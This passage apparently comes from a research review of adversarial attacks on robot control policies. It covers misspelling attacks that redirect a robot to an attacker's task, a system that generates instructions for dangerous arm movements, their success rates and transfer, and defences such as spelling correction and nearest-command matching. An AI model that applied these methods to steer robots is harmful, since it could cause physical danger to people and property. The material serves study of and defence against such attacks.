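*JailWAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of rollouts in another way. It attacks world action models, which predict future camera images along with the robot's actions. A language model writes instructions that openly describe dangerous movements. For each instruction, the robot's model predicts a sequence of actions from the starting situation, software draws the path, and a small classifier rates the danger. Only instructions rated risky are run in a full simulation, which people then review.

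The classifier can rate 100 paths in less than a second. But a path predicted from the start doesn't include the robot's reactions to what happens later, so the screening may miss some dangerous instructions and let some harmless ones through. The reported success rate of 84.2% on one model, LingBot-VA, also needs careful reading, because it includes arms that get stuck as well as arms that swing wildly or hit something.

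### A bound on the final error

Puthumanaillam and colleagues give a mathematical reason for testing candidates on the situations they create. Take a reference run in which the robot receives the plain instruction for the attacker's task and completes it. At each step k of the attacked run, let εₖ be the difference between the robot's actual movement and the movement the plain instruction would produce in the same situation. After K steps, the distance δ between the two runs is at most

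δ_K ≤ L_u × Σₖ α^(K−1−k) εₖ, where α = L_s + L_u L_ref

and k runs from 0 to K − 1. The three constants are upper limits. L_s limits how much a gap between two runs can grow in one step if the movements are the same, L_u limits how much a difference in movement adds to the gap, and L_ref limits how strongly the reference movement depends on the situation. The proof follows from a single step, which multiplies the existing gap by at most α and adds at most L_u εₖ. Both runs start from the same position, so the gap is zero at first.

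Suppose the gripper moves along a line and each movement is added to its position, so L_s and L_u are both 1. Under the plain instruction, the gripper covers 20% of the remaining distance to the bowl at each step, so L_ref is 0.2 and α is 1.2. The misspelt instruction makes each of 20 movements 0.1 cm too long. In the bound, the first error is multiplied by 1.2¹⁹, or about 32, and the last by 1. The multipliers add to 187, so the bound is 18.7 cm.

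The real gap is much smaller because a gripper that has gone too far has less distance left to cover, so its next movement is shorter. Each step multiplies the existing gap by 0.8 rather than 1.2, and after 20 steps the gap is about 0.5 cm. If the egg has to land within 3 cm of the centre of the bowl, the attack succeeds, but the bound doesn't prove it. The bound has to hold even for robots whose reactions make errors worse, so it doesn't account for reactions that correct them.

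Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also acknowledge that the assumptions can fail when a gripper touches an object, because a tiny difference in position can then determine whether it grasps the object or knocks it over. They don't estimate the constants for a real policy, so the bound can't be used to predict how often the attack will work. It does show why the attacker should measure errors along the attacked run and why early errors can matter most.

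### What the success rates count

The full attack succeeded on 82.8% to 97.5% of attempts, depending on the policy. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, except for the last column, which gives the median number of characters changed in successful attacks.

| Policy | Output | Original task, no attack | Attacker's task, asked directly | Attack success | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
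| OpenVLA | Tokens | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| MolmoAct | Tokens | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| π0-FAST | Tokens | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| π0.5 | Continuous | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | Continuous | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| SmolVLA | Continuous | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| Octo | Continuous | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
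| VLA-0 | Numbers as text | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

An attempt counts only if the robot could do both tasks when asked directly. This is a sensible way to test whether the edited text controls the robot, but it excludes many cases for the weaker policies. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task only 69.4% of the time when asked directly, so the attack could have worked on at most about 64% of all task pairs. For π0.5, the equivalent figure is about 89%.

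For each episode, the search could also run 128 rollouts from one starting position, and the final test reused that position. For policies that involve chance, such as π0.5, the final test also used a fixed random seed. The simulated results therefore don't show whether a misspelling would still work if the egg were 2 cm further left.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tabletop tasks for a real robot arm, the small SO-100. They searched for attacks directly on the arm, using fewer rollouts than in simulation, while a person reset the objects between runs. They then tested each attack 15 times, shifting the objects by up to about 3 cm and turning them by up to about 15 degrees. They report that the arm did the original tasks reliably with the correct instruction, but success collapsed with the edited one. So the edits can still work when the scene changes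 slightly, at least when the search also included such changes.

Training may have made these robots unusually sensitive to spelling. Each hardware task had 50 demonstrations, all with the same standard wording, so this training included no misspelt words. Adding misspelt instructions to the demonstrations would be an obvious remedy to test.

An experiment on π0.5's internal activations also suggests that the misspelt word causes the change in movement. Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave the policy an edited instruction but replaced its activations for the misspelt destination with those for the correct spelling. The policy's first movement then no longer resembled the one for the attacker's task. Replacing the activations for other words in the instruction had little effect.

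### From one policy to another

The results for π0-FAST show why the failure of one attack method is weak evidence that a policy is safe. RoboGCG never froze π0-FAST in Li and colleagues' tests, but the redirection search succeeded 95.6% of the time on a version of the same policy. The two studies count different outcomes as success, and the redirection search has an advantage because it compares finished movements and so doesn't depend on how the policy encodes its actions.

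Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran a new search for each policy, and searched on the real arm instead of reusing texts from simulation. Their results therefore show that the method works on many policies, but not that any particular edited instruction does. A misspelling changes how the tokenizer splits a word, so it may not have the same effect on a policy with a different tokenizer.

SABER provides better evidence of transfer. Its attacker was trained only against π0.5, but it lowered success by 15.0 to 26.7 points on the five other policies, compared with 16.7 on π0.5 itself. This shows transfer of a trained attacker that writes an edit for each instruction, not of a fixed string. If many of its edits change the instruction's meaning, this transfer is unsurprising, since they would affect any policy that follows instructions.

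### Correcting the command before the robot acts

Robot commands are short and often come from a small set, which makes them easier to clean up than chat messages. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning up commands to π0.5 on the Goal suite. They ran a new search against each defence, so the attacker could adapt to it.

| Treatment of the instruction | Attack success | Normal performance kept |
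|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Standardise spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replace with the nearest known command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

(The paper's main results give 97.9% for the same policy and suite without a defence, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

The test favours the last two defences. Every attack text must reduce to the original command after spelling correction, and the original must also be its closest match among the known commands. The defences use almost the same procedures, so they should nearly always recover the original instruction. It is therefore surprising that 7.4% of the attacks still work. Puthumanaillam and colleagues explain that the defence can match a text to the wrong command, but the checks on the attack should exclude most such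 texts.

The results therefore apply to an attacker who has to disguise the edit as a typing error. If nobody reads the instruction before it reaches the robot, the attacker can replace "put the egg in the pan" with "put the egg in the bowl". Both are known commands, so the defence would pass the replacement on unchanged.

Replacing every instruction with the nearest known command also gives up much of what a language interface is for. The 94.2% in the table comes from benchmark tasks with a fixed set of commands. In open-ended use, people will ask for things that aren't on the list, and this defence always picks the closest entry. If a user says "put the egg next to the pan", which isn't on the list, the robot may put the egg in the pan. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give a similar example with a mug and a plate. The robot could instead ask the user to confirm whenever no known command is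 a close match, but the user would have to answer more questions, and the robot still couldn't do anything that isn't on the list.

Spelling correction leaves more freedom, but it can change a rare word into a common one, such as "pan" into "pen" if the dictionary lacks "pan". Written warnings, which helped protect Gemini from planted text, may not be an option. When Li and colleagues put a protective sentence in front of the instructions to OpenVLA, their trigger attack stopped working completely, but the robot also no longer completed any of its normal tasks.
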